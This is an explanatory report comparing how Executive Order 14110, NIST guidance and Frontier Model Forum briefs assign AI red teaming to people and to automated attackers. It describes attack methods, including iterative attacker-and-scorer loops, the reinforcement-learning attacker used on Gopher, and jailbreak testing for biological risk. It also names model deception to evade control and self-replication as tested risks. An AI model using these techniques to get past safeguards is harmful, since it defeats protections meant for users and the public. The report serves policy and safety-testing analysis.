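# How governments and industry bodies define the roles of human and automated red teaming

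## What did Executive Order 14110 mean by AI red teaming?

Red teaming is the practice of testing a plan, an organization or a system by acting as its adversary. AI red teaming is structured testing that tries to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find its flaws. A red teamer might try to talk a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent, or hide an instruction in an email that an AI assistant will later summarize. People, AI or both together can do this work. Four bodies have published texts relevant to how it is divided between them: the White House, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Frontier Model Forum (an industry group of large AI developers), and the UK AI Security Institute.

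The "red" in "red teaming" comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia's forces and red ones for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with a red team playing the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators act like attackers and look for weaknesses in classified systems. Cybersecurity firms later automated part of the job with tools that probe an organization's defenses continuously instead of once or twice a year.

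Few AI researchers knew the term "AI red teaming" when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By August 2023, thousands of hackers at the DEF CON conference were trying, with White House backing, to make chatbots reveal credit card details and give stalking instructions, as Axios reported in *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out*.

### Human, automated and mixed red teaming

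In human red teaming, people devise the attacks and judge the results. Who these people are and how long they spend vary a great deal. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, most of them run by AI companies. The testers were hand-picked experts in some exercises and crowdworkers or conference visitors in others. The crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept returning to topics where harmful answers were easy to get. Two of the exercises involved six or seven months of red teaming before release.

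Automated red teaming uses software, usually a language model, to carry out the attack. The attacker model receives a goal and writes a prompt, and the target model answers. A classifier or another language model often scores the answer. The attacker then revises its prompt and tries again until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out. The scorer is a weak point because, as Feffer and colleagues note, developers often train such classifiers on existing datasets, which cover only certain kinds of offensive reply.

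Much real work is mixed. Microsoft's AI red team has tested more than 100 products, and Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe how its members use PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that generates prompts, runs multi-step attacks and scores replies. People still choose which risks to pursue. They also call in specialists for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team found language models unreliable as judges. (NIST has its own name for the combination, human/AI red teaming.)

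An automated benchmark differs from automated red teaming because it uses a fixed set of questions or tasks. If a model refuses one question, the next stays the same, whereas an automated attacker can respond to the refusal with a role-play or a translation into another language. Using the same questions makes models easy to compare, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out. But a dataset can only measure harms that its makers already had in mind. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate AI's real-world effects, draws a similar contrast between static benchmarks and red teaming that simulates real use. The distinction is sometimes blurry. For example, a script that replays a stored list of old attack prompts unchanged is closer to a benchmark, even if it is labeled red teaming.

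We can compare the four bodies by asking whether each one's text allows automation, whether it requires people, and whether it says that automation alone is enough. A text that allows automated attackers does not necessarily say that they are enough on their own.

### The two sentences of section 3(d)

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 30, 2023. An executive order is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies, and this one defined AI red-teaming in section 3(d).

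The first sentence of the definition in Executive Order 14110 describes AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ..." often done in controlled conditions and with the developers. It defines the activity by its structure and purpose and doesn't specify who or what does the testing, so a person typing prompts and a program generating them could both qualify. It mentions developers only as collaborators, and the word "often" makes their involvement optional.

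The definition's second sentence comes closest to identifying who does the red teaming. It describes AI red-teaming as "most often performed by dedicated 'red teams' that adopt adversarial methods" to look for problems such as discriminatory output, unforeseen behavior, and potential for misuse. This is a description of common practice, not a requirement; elsewhere, the order uses "shall" for requirements. The words "most often" leave room for red teaming without dedicated teams or adversarial methods. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a policy group, also noted that testing under the definition did not necessarily have to involve adversarial attacks.

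The word "team" is a weak basis for concluding that the order legally required human testers. Most readers in 2023 would have taken a team to mean a group of people, but usage was already changing. Feffer and colleagues sorted red teams into three types by composition, one of which consisted of language models. Of the 104 research papers they surveyed, 42 combined manual work with AI, typically by having a model generate test cases, while only 20 relied on purely manual work.

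Two other provisions give a little evidence of what the drafters meant. In section 4.3(b), Biden told the Defense and Homeland Security departments to run pilot projects that used AI, including large language models, to help find and fix vulnerabilities in government software. So the drafters knew that AI could look for flaws, and they did not exclude it from red teaming. They also put benchmarks in a separate provision, section 4.1(a)(i)(C), which suggests that they distinguished benchmarking from red teaming. But the first sentence of the definition is broad enough to include a benchmark that someone runs to find flaws.

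The order did not mention automation, so it allowed automated red teaming. It also did not require people to take part, but it left open whether automation alone would be enough.

### What hung on the definition

Two duties depended on these sentences. Section 4.1(a)(ii) gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to establish guidelines that would enable developers to conduct red-teaming tests. The guidelines were especially for developers of "dual-use foundation models," the order's term for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Section 3(k) gave examples of such models, including those that make it substantially easier for non-experts to build biological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

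Under section 4.2(a)(i)(C), the Commerce Department also had to require companies developing these models to report the models' results in red-team testing based on NIST's guidance, and the steps the companies had taken to meet safety objectives. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over private industry for national defense.

NIST's guidance did not exist yet, so the drafters wrote interim rules. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. And until NIST had written its guidance, companies had to include the results of any red-team testing they had conducted in these areas:

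- lowering the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that a model could replicate or spread itself

The interim wording covered tests that a company "has conducted," so it required developers to disclose results but not to run tests. A developer that had never tested for self-replication had no results on it to report.

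In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making the reporting duty a standing regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced a proposed rule that would require developers of the most powerful models to report, among other things, the results of their red teaming.

### A developer with nothing but an automated attacker

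Suppose that in March 2024 a company has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that its only red teaming is automated. One language model spends two weeks trying to get the new model to help with biological weapons and software exploits, another scores the replies, and the company's engineers look at the final success rates. No person devises an attack or reads a transcript.

| Words of the order | The company's test | Result |
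|---|---|---|
| "structured testing effort" | A planned campaign with set goals and a scoring method | Satisfied |
| "to find flaws and vulnerabilities" | The attacker looks for dangerous answers the model should refuse | Satisfied |
| "often in a controlled environment" | The company ran it in-house | Satisfied, though optional |
| "most often performed by dedicated 'red teams'" | No human team took part | Unusual, but no breach |
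| "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" | Results exist for biology and software exploits | The company must report them |
| "based on guidance developed by NIST" | NIST has not yet written any | Open |

The company has a good argument that it red-teamed its model, and it would have to report what it found in two of the four areas. It has nothing to report on the other two and has broken no rule. The order leaves open whether the test was any good. If the scoring model scored a vague but workable answer about a pathogen as harmless, the success rate is too low, and section 4.2 did not require a biologist to check. The text also did not expressly require the company to tell Commerce that no person had been involved.

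The wide definition was at least useful for collecting information. If it had covered only human red teaming, the company could have withheld its automated findings on the ground that they weren't red-team results. But a wide definition is much less useful for judging whether a model has had adequate testing, because almost any test qualifies.

### Too vague, or rightly open?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected that the order defined red teaming too broadly. In security, the term usually means imitating an attacker's moves against an organization's defenses. The order's definition covered many kinds of tests of both security and ordinary functioning, arguably including penetration tests, bug bounties and automated scanning. The Center worried that people would conflate these practices, although each has its own method. If the definition includes automated scanning, it surely includes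 automated red teaming too, so this criticism also supports the permissive reading.

Feffer and colleagues went further and called red teaming at this level of description "strikingly vague." The definition left open which risks red teaming should catch, how to organize it, who besides the developers should take part and with what resources, and whether it suffices on its own. They doubted that a regulator could build requirements on such a term. The six exercises they studied differed in goals, staffing and disclosure. All six found problematic behavior, but none ended in a decision to withhold the model. The researchers acknowledge that six publicly documented cases are a small sample and that companies may do more than they disclose. In comments to NIST, even firms with red-teaming experience asked for a clearer definition and concrete guidance.

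Majumdar and colleagues argue that much of what is now called red teaming is testing that companies could structure and automate with established security tools. In their view, red teaming proper is a group of people with different expertise questioning a project's assumptions, starting with whether it needs AI at all. On that view, the order's phrase "structured testing effort" covers the testing a machine can do but leaves out this questioning.

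There is a reasonable case for the choice in Biden's order to define red teaming loosely and leave the details to NIST. The field was young, and a rule that fixed its methods in October 2023 would have become outdated. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the growing number and variety of Microsoft's products made fully manual testing impractical, so a rule requiring manual work would have hindered the automation they came to rely on. They also found that individual frameworks are often too restrictive, and they still listed standardization as an open question in 2025.

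That is a reason to let developers choose their method, but not much of a reason to let them leave it unreported. Feffer and colleagues propose questions for every exercise, including who was on the team, which automated tools it used and why. If developers had been required to answer those questions, they could still have worked however they liked, and the government would at least have known whether a reported result came from a virologist or a script.

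### Revocation, and the order of June 2026

The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and confirmed the revocation in a letter to the Speaker of the House that March. The revocation ended the order's reporting mandate, but it did not automatically undo work that agencies had already done. Trump told the directors of two of his policy councils to review that work and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. The definition has outlasted the order because NIST reuses it in its own guidance.

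Trump's order on advanced AI of June 2, 2026, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not use the term "red teaming" or say who should do it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), in a version that already notes the revocation of Executive Order 14110, had predicted that red teaming would certainly appear in later efforts to regulate generative AI. Section 3 of the new order provides for a classified "benchmarking process" that measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models," and developers may then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Under the same section, none of this may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

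"Benchmarking" might suggest fixed tests run by software, but the text doesn't rule out that people could also attack the models. There is also no public definition of a covered frontier model, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out, and the same agency director sets the standard and applies it. The administration finalized the voluntary framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

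## Which red-teaming tasks does NIST give to people and which to AI?

Executive Order 14110 left the details of AI red teaming to NIST, which has addressed them in several documents. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* volume on generative AI, usually known as the Generative AI Profile or NIST AI 600-1, has the most information on who does the red teaming. The final version is dated July 2024, and following it is voluntary.

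### Red teaming as public feedback

An appendix to the Profile puts AI red teaming under "structured public feedback." The other examples, participatory engagement (such as focus groups and surveys) and field testing of how people use a system in realistic conditions, both depend on people. NIST also tells organizations that run feedback activities to follow the rules for research on human subjects, including informed consent and compensation, which apply only to people. It says automated error collection often lacks the context and depth of direct input from users, and suggests red teaming as one way to get outside input.

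According to the Profile, the quality of red teaming depends on the team's background and expertise, including its knowledge of the subject and of the culture in which people will use the system. A team with a mix of disciplines and demographic backgrounds can find flaws in more contexts. NIST also wants organizations to analyze the results further before acting on them. This fits with a warning by Feffer and colleagues, in a paper listed in the Profile's bibliography, that treating red teaming as a cure-all verges on "security theater."

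The Profile then lists four types of red teaming. Suppose a city wants to test a chatbot that tells tenants about their rights.

For general public red teaming, the city could give a few hundred tenants instructions and ask them to try to get bad advice from the chatbot. The tenants need no technical knowledge, and they know how someone with an eviction notice words a question. NIST expects this type of red teaming to work better with large groups. For expert red teaming, the city would hire housing lawyers, who would catch confident but wrong answers about notice periods.

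The combination type is for cases where specialists are hard to find. If the city could get only two lawyers, they might check and sharpen prompts that the tenants had written. In human/AI red teaming, generative AI works with a human team, specialist or not. A language model could turn each of the lawyers' prompts into 500 variants, some in slang and some in Spanish, and the lawyers could read the answers that looked worst.

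None of NIST's four types of red teaming uses AI alone. The phrase "GAI-led" (led by generative AI) appears only in the description of the human/AI type. But NIST introduces the list by saying that various types may be appropriate, and it does not rule out others. It also sets no minimum for the human share. The company in the earlier example, whose engineers only looked at the success rates of an automated attacker, could call those engineers its human team, though this would stretch the phrase a good deal.

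NIST says AI-led red teaming "can be more cost effective than human red-teamers alone," but it gives no figures. The saving presumably depends on how many of the results a person has to read. NIST also says that human-led and AI-led red teaming may be better suited to eliciting different types of harm, but it doesn't say which harms suit which, so it gives developers little help in dividing the work. If the two methods do differ in this way, a developer that used only one would probably miss harms that the other is better at finding.

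### Who performs the actions in the tables?

Most of the Profile consists of tables of suggested actions, each with its own code. Eleven actions mention red teaming, but most don't specify who or what should do it. For example, MS-2.7-007 calls for red-teaming a system's resistance to attacks such as prompt injection and model extraction. MS-2.10-001 calls for red teaming to find privacy leaks, and MP-5.1-005 suggests it as a way to discover unforeseen failures. An automated attacker could carry out any of these.

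NIST lists "AI Actor Tasks" under each table, with entries such as "Domain Experts" and "End-Users." The list covers the whole table, and NIST warns that not every entry applies to every action, so readers can't tell from the list alone who should carry out a particular action.

Some of NIST's actions suggest that people do the red teaming. MS-1.1-008 and MS-1.3-002 classify red teaming as a "structured human feedback" exercise, and MS-1.1-006 mentions it as a way to get direct feedback from affected communities. Under MS-1.3-003, organizations are to verify that those who conduct human feedback exercises are not directly involved in developing the same model. MS-2.8-002 calls for documenting the instructions given to red-teamers, which for an automated attacker would presumably mean keeping its prompts.

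The tables are therefore less strict than the appendix. A developer could automate all of its security red teaming without going against any particular action. Even for bias, NIST suggests red teaming with counterfactual prompts, in which the tester changes one detail, such as a person's gender, and compares the answers. A script can do that easily, but the same action also recommends field tests with different groups of people, and metrics developed with experts and affected communities.

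### Cheap tests first

The Profile covers generative AI in general. For the most dangerous models, the main text is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1. Like the Profile, it is voluntary. NIST released the first draft on July 26, 2024, and lists it under the order's task of developing guidelines for AI red teaming. More than 70 experts commented on that draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST released the second draft on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order, and accepted comments until March 15.

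The glossary of the second draft keeps the order's definition of AI red-teaming almost word for word, but the practices in the main text are more specific. They treat whether a model can do something dangerous as a separate question from whether an attacker could get past the safeguards meant to prevent it. NIST uses the term "red-teaming" mainly for testing the safeguards.

Practice 4.1, which covers capabilities, suggests that developers consider automated or otherwise inexpensive tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the results are unclear or worrying, they should move on to more expensive and more precise measurements. NIST reasons that a model that fails an easy task will probably fail a related but much harder one, whereas passing the easy task proves little. It also notes that an inexpensive benchmark may suggest a danger that more realistic testing does not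 confirm.

A reassuring result is reliable only if the testers tried to draw out the model's full capabilities, so the draft recommends adjusting the prompts, adding software tools or fine-tuning the model. If a real attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, the developer should allow for the difference. NIST also wants relevant experts to help create the evaluations, so people have a role even in tests that software runs and scores.

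### Could an automated attacker be the red team?

Practice 4.2, on safeguards, describes the red team in some detail, but NIST never says that the team's members must be human. The table compares the practice's main criteria for the team with what an automated attacker could offer. The judgments in the right-hand column are not NIST's.

| What Practice 4.2 asks for | Could an automated attacker meet it? |
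|---|---|
| Ability to succeed at the task, including relevant expertise | Yes, if it is good enough, which the developer would have to check |
| Independence from the developer | Depends on who built it and who runs it |
| Diversity of perspectives | Difficult for one model, easier for several unrelated ones |
| No incentives that conflict with the goal | A model has no job to lose, but its operator may, and its training may make it refuse to attack |
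| Expertise, resources and time comparable to a real attacker's | Strong on speed and volume, weaker on anything that needs a laboratory |
| Accountability for completing the task | Only through the people who run it |

Diversity is probably the hardest of these. A model can write a thousand attacks that differ in wording but use the same few ideas. In the Profile, NIST warns of "algorithmic monocultures," where many organizations rely on the same model and become prone to the same failures. Red teaming could have a similar problem if every developer used the same attacker model.

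Purely human teams also compare poorly with real attackers. NIST notes that cyber criminals already use software to automate parts of their attacks. If the people most likely to misuse a model would send it 50,000 automated prompts, ten specialists typing by hand for a week are not comparable to them. Practice 4.2 allows a developer to compensate, such as by giving the red team extra access or breaking its task into smaller pieces, but an obvious remedy is to give the specialists an automated attacker as well.

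An outside team that ran such a tool and took responsibility for the results could meet all the criteria. In the Profile's terms, this would be human/AI red teaming. If the developer ran the tool on its own model and nobody examined the results, the independence and accountability criteria would be hard to meet, however good the tool's attacks were.

### Testing whether a model helps someone make a virus

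An appendix to AI 800-1 applies these practices to chemical and biological weapons. For example, a developer might fear that its new model could help a lone actor with little training make a known virus that spreads between people.

People start the process by describing the threat. NIST advises developers to work with subject-matter experts, and it notes that US government agencies know things about threat actors that companies don't. The developer and its advisers decide who the attacker might be and which steps the attacker would find hardest without help. One such step may be troubleshooting failed experiments.

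The next step is an automated benchmark, usually of hundreds or thousands of questions about biology and laboratory work. The inquiry may end here, based on the automated results. In NIST's example, researchers have already tested another model, A, in laboratory studies and found that it helps people synthesize viruses. The new model, B, does significantly worse than A on questions about laboratory troubleshooting. The developer might conclude, without having anyone try B in a lab, that B's risk is manageable.

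This inference is weaker than it looks, because a model can perform clearly worse than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. It would be safer to compare B with a model that had proved to be of little help. Both comparisons rely on earlier studies with human participants.

Benchmarks are less likely to settle whether the strongest models have a dangerous capability. NIST wrote in January 2025 that tasks simpler than the misuse itself often have limited value, because the best models often match human experts on them. Models have improved a great deal since then. In the appendix, NIST also tells developers to err on the side of caution when results conflict, and to guard against wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

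If model B does well on the benchmark, the developer can ask it for complete instructions for specific laboratory tasks. Virologists can then judge whether the answers are accurate and would work in practice, or talk to the model the way a malicious user might. NIST says emerging systems for automated expert assessment "may complement human evaluation" here, though they are still in development for specialized fields. Elsewhere in the draft, NIST warns that automated grading can introduce further error. An AI grader might therefore sort through 2,000 answers, but nothing in the draft supports replacing the virologists with it.

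The developer may also run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. For example, novices might try to make a harmless virus that poses similar technical problems to the dangerous one. Software can't replace the novices, because the study measures what people can do with the model's help. NIST considers laboratory studies the most comprehensive evidence, but also the most resource-intensive.

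If the model does turn out to help, the developer adds safeguards, and red teaming under Practice 4.2 begins only after that. The biological appendix recommends red teaming that simulates sophisticated jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), but does not specify who should do it. An automated attacker could search for prompts that get past the safeguards, but the developer would probably want a virologist again to judge the answers.

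More of the testing can be automated in cybersecurity. A test can hide a piece of text, called a flag, in a vulnerable computer system, and the model passes if it finds and submits the flag, so no expert has to judge whether the attack worked. NIST notes that automated tests are less mature for social engineering (manipulating people) because the outcome depends on how people react.

### The ARIA pilot and two newer drafts

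NIST has since published a report on a pilot evaluation and drafts on benchmarks and on assessing AI systems generally.

The pilot was for ARIA, a program for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. The report on the pilot, NIST AI 700-2 (NIST, November 2025), defines red teaming as adversarial prompting or stress testing "by human testers." It separates this from "model testing," which uses a fixed set of prompts. An automated attacker that adapts its prompts to the model's answers fits neither definition. But the definitions apply only within that report, so they don't set a general rule that red-teamers must be human.

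The red-teamers attacked three kinds of chatbot. They tried to make the first reveal the plots of TV shows, a harmless stand-in for private or dangerous information. They tried to make the second suggest recipes containing ingredients the user had ruled out, and the third give false travel information, such as directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu. A chatbot also failed if it withheld permitted information. Afterwards, NIST asked the red-teamers whether they had changed their strategy, how many attacks had worked and how much effort the attacks took. It also asked whether the chatbots had given harmful answers outside the task, which a program checking only for spoilers would probably miss.

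The published example scores run up to 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Human red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 |

The red-teamers got a higher risk score than the fixed prompts for the travel planner and the TV guide, but a lower one for the meal planner. This suggests the two methods can rate the same system quite differently. However, each task had only three to eight fixed prompts, and these results don't show how an automated attacker would have done.

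Human annotators could not always tell whether a chatbot had broken its rules. Before NIST calibrated the annotations, they were unsure in 111 of 741 judgments (15%). Automated scorers will also have to score borderline responses, and a scorer that can only choose "safe" or "unsafe" would hide the uncertainty.

In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, released NIST AI 800-2, an initial public draft on automated benchmarks, for comment until March 31. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, says automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" but may be particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources.

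The announcement is only about benchmarks and doesn't mention red teaming, so it isn't a judgment on automated red teaming. CAISI asked commenters when benchmarks are more or less useful than other kinds of evaluation, and said it expected to write guidelines on further kinds.

The newest document is the initial public draft of NIST AI 200-2, which was open for comment from August 7 to October 6, 2026. NIST's announcement, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes the draft's four-stage method for building an assessment to suit an organization's own goals. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The announcement doesn't mention red teaming either. The framework is meant to be adaptable, so an organization could presumably include human red teaming, automated red teaming or both, but it would have to look elsewhere for advice on choosing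 between them.

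## How does the Frontier Model Forum describe human and automated red teaming?

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum's *Membership* page lists these six companies as current members. Applicants must show, among other things, that their safety reviews can delay or stop a release, and they must fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. None of the membership criteria mentions red teaming.

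The Forum's briefs and reports are not binding, even on its members. For example, *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards." These texts are also the companies' accounts of their own work, so they are more useful for learning how developers divide red teaming between humans and automated tools than for judging the quality of that work.

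### Four case studies

The Frontier Model Forum's *What is red teaming?* came out on October 24, 2023, six days before Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It is the only issue brief devoted to red teaming among the 18 in the Forum's *Publications* list.

The Forum defines red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to find harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. Biden's order mentioned dedicated "red teams" as the usual testers, but the Forum's definition doesn't specify who does the testing, so either a person or a program could qualify. The definition also covers more than a model's answers, so looking for a badly secured database behind a chatbot would arguably count as red teaming.

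The brief includes four case studies, one from each company that belonged to the Forum at the time. Three of them describe only human attackers.

| Company | What it tested | Who or what attacked | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, first round | GPT-4, before Microsoft added safeguards | In-house experts in law, policy, security and other fields | More than 20 people |
| Microsoft, second round | Bing Chat, with safeguards | In-house experts | More than 50 people, in weekly sprints |
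| OpenAI | Early versions of GPT-4 | Outside researchers and industry professionals | 41 people |
| Anthropic | Its own model, for biological risk | Biosecurity experts | More than 150 hours over six months |
| Google DeepMind | A chatbot based on its Gopher model | Another language model | Hundreds of thousands of questions |

Microsoft learned of GPT-4 in October 2022 and began with an open-ended search for as many failures as possible. It also gave a few national security specialists access to the model and interviewed them. For Bing Chat, the experts attacked priority features each week, wrote up the results and worked with the teams that measured and fixed problems. They still found risks that were not on their list from the first round.

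OpenAI started recruiting experts in August 2022. It chose fields where earlier models had caused problems or where users were showing more interest, including chemistry, nuclear risks, law and education. The experts tested GPT-4 over several rounds as OpenAI added safeguards. OpenAI found the exercise very useful for understanding a new model, but did not consider it a comprehensive evaluation.

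Anthropic, which called red teaming "more art than science," first worked with experts to identify which biological threats mattered most, what stopped people from carrying them out, and which tasks would show that a model could help. The experts then probed the model at length, after Anthropic taught them how to jailbreak it and gave them an interface without the monitoring on its public products. The group spent 150 hours on the work in total, or about six hours a week. The experts found that models could sometimes produce expert-level information, though not often in most of the areas they studied, and that larger models seemed more capable.

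The case studies are decent evidence of how Microsoft and OpenAI staffed red teaming in 2022 and 2023. But they don't include the number of failures either company's testers found or the hours OpenAI's 41 experts spent, so they don't show whether 41 people were enough.

### The Gopher experiment

Google DeepMind's case study is the only automated one. It summarizes an experiment that Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, ran on a chatbot based on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The method had three stages:

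1. Gopher itself wrote the questions. In the simplest version, its prompt was just the beginning of a numbered list of "questions to ask someone," which the model continued.
2. The chatbot answered each question.
3. A classifier estimated how likely each answer was to be offensive.

No person had to write an attack or read every answer. But the scoring still depended on earlier human red teaming, because the classifier, a smaller version of Gopher, was trained to recognize offensive replies using a dataset of paid workers' attempts to provoke a chatbot.

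The Forum's brief misreports the main result of Perez and colleagues by saying that the full range of methods produced approximately 500,000 questions "that elicited offensive responses." The researchers generated about 500,000 questions with the simplest method alone, and only 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew replies that the classifier rated offensive. The other methods found more failures, but the researchers put the overall total in the tens of thousands.

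Those other methods learned from the questions that had worked. One put five earlier questions into the prompt as examples, favoring those that had drawn offensive replies. Another fine-tuned the attacker on the successful questions. The most aggressive method used reinforcement learning to reward the attacker for provoking offensive replies. The reward was −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's estimated probability that the reply was offensive, so a reply rated 0.5 earned about 0.7 and one rated 0.99 earned about 4.6. To keep the attacker from repeating itself, the researchers also penalized it for straying too far from its original writing style, with a weight, α, that set the strength of the penalty.

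With α at 0.3, more than 40% of the attacker's questions drew an offensive reply. But the questions were repetitive, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible," as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" With α at 0.4, the questions were about as varied as those written by paid human adversaries, and about as likely to draw an offensive reply.

The Forum's summary leaves out this trade-off between difficulty and diversity. The Forum says the learning methods made the questions harder while keeping them diverse, which was true of the version with five examples. But fine-tuning made the questions less varied, and reinforcement learning made them very repetitive when it was most successful. If a developer reports a 40% success rate without reporting how varied the questions were, it might have found the same weakness thousands of times.

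The experiment also shows concretely how human and automated attacks can differ, which NIST's Generative AI Profile does not. Of the questions people wrote, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for reinforcement learning and 2.3% for the simplest method. People relied more on provocation, while the model more often found harmless-looking questions that drew offensive answers. Perez and colleagues took this as a sign that the two approaches catch different failures, and they presented theirs as a complement to manual testing. They also warned that classifiers are often inaccurate or biased. People can check the answers a classifier flags, but they may never see the harmful ones it misses. Lowering the threshold for "offensive" catches more of these but also raises more false alarms.

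This work predates ChatGPT. The target was a chatbot that followed a handwritten prompt, and the main harm was rude or hateful language. The percentages are of little use for judging today's attackers or models, although an automated attacker can still keep repeating one trick or have a poor scorer.

### Turning experts' findings into repeatable tests

The Frontier Model Forum describes limits to both human and automated red teaming. Manual testing depends on the tester's creativity, which can lead to critical oversights, and Google DeepMind proposed automation as a complement. Microsoft found that its weekly red teaming sprints did not replace measurement at scale. An expert who gets one dangerous answer has shown that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

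Microsoft therefore used its experts' examples as "seeds" for larger test sets, and Anthropic turned what its biologists had learned into repeatable quantitative tests. The brief doesn't explain how either company did this, but *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the image generator DALL-E 3. Human red-teamers found several gaps, including prompts that produced sexually explicit images and images that could spread misinformation. For some of these gaps, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts based on the red-teamers' own. DALL-E 3 receives its requests from a language model, so a GPT-4 classifier checked whether that model refused each bad prompt or rewrote it into an acceptable one.

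OpenAI could then repeat the test without rehiring the red-teamers. But by then the test was closer to an automated benchmark than to red teaming, because the prompts no longer changed in response to the answers. It also covered mainly variations on what people had already found, so finding a new kind of attack would still require a new search.

Ahmad and colleagues divide red teaming into manual, automated and mixed methods, and OpenAI has used all three. Their mixed category resembles NIST's human/AI red teaming. They consider outside experts especially valuable when a model can do something new and nobody yet knows what a good benchmark would measure. For example, red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice.

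But human testing is expensive, and repeatedly reading disturbing material can harm testers. Testing also gets harder as models improve, because testers need to know more to judge the answers. Ahmad and colleagues hope that better automation will reduce these problems and free people for the most valuable work. This is one member's view, and they don't give a rule for deciding which work is most valuable.

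### Who does the testing in the later briefs?

Since 2023, the Frontier Model Forum has covered red teaming within texts on other subjects, some of which present automation mainly as a way to add variety to tests. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, which the Forum published in July 2024, suggests automated prompt generation because small changes in wording can change a model's answer substantially. It also recommends consulting subject-matter experts throughout an evaluation. *Frontier Mitigations* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) suggests using generative models to create test cases for individual safeguards. For testing safeguards together, it lists options that mostly rely on people, such as outside red teams and bug bounties (rewards for anyone who reports a flaw).

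Two Frontier Model Forum briefs of December 20, 2024 address more directly who does the red teaming. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* states that some companies use automated red teaming, but that human experts often do the work. The Forum's taxonomy for biology describes automated red teaming as still "under development" and the interaction between human experts and the model as a key element of red teaming. The Forum doesn't explain why the two briefs differ. One likely reason is that software can recognize an insult more easily than it can tell whether a laboratory protocol would work.

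The general taxonomy also separates tests of what a model can do at its most capable from tests of its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum expects safeguard tests to be automated more often, since this makes them easier to repeat and compare, and capability tests to involve people more often. NIST's misuse guidelines instead suggest starting with cheap automated tests for capabilities and using a red team mainly for safeguards. A developer could follow both, but one with a small budget might have to choose between automating its safeguard tests and getting a skilled red team to do them.

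The reports of 2025 and early 2026 put even more emphasis on people. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) defines red-teaming exercises as "structured testing efforts where experts simulate potential attacks or deliberate misuse." Taken literally, this definition would cover an automated attacker only if experts were using it. The report also describes expert-led red teaming as slower than automated evaluations but able to probe complex scenarios more deeply.

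The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is a little more open to automation. It describes red teaming as mainly the work of human security experts, but says it is starting to include automated testing. It also calls human-led methods potentially "more adaptable and nuanced" than automated evaluations. Both reports, though, compare human-led methods with automated evaluations in general, such as benchmarks, which is weak evidence that those methods are better than an automated attacker that adapts to each refusal. The wording also seems to lag behind what some members do. Microsoft's red team, for example, had described its use of the PyRIT toolkit a year earlier.

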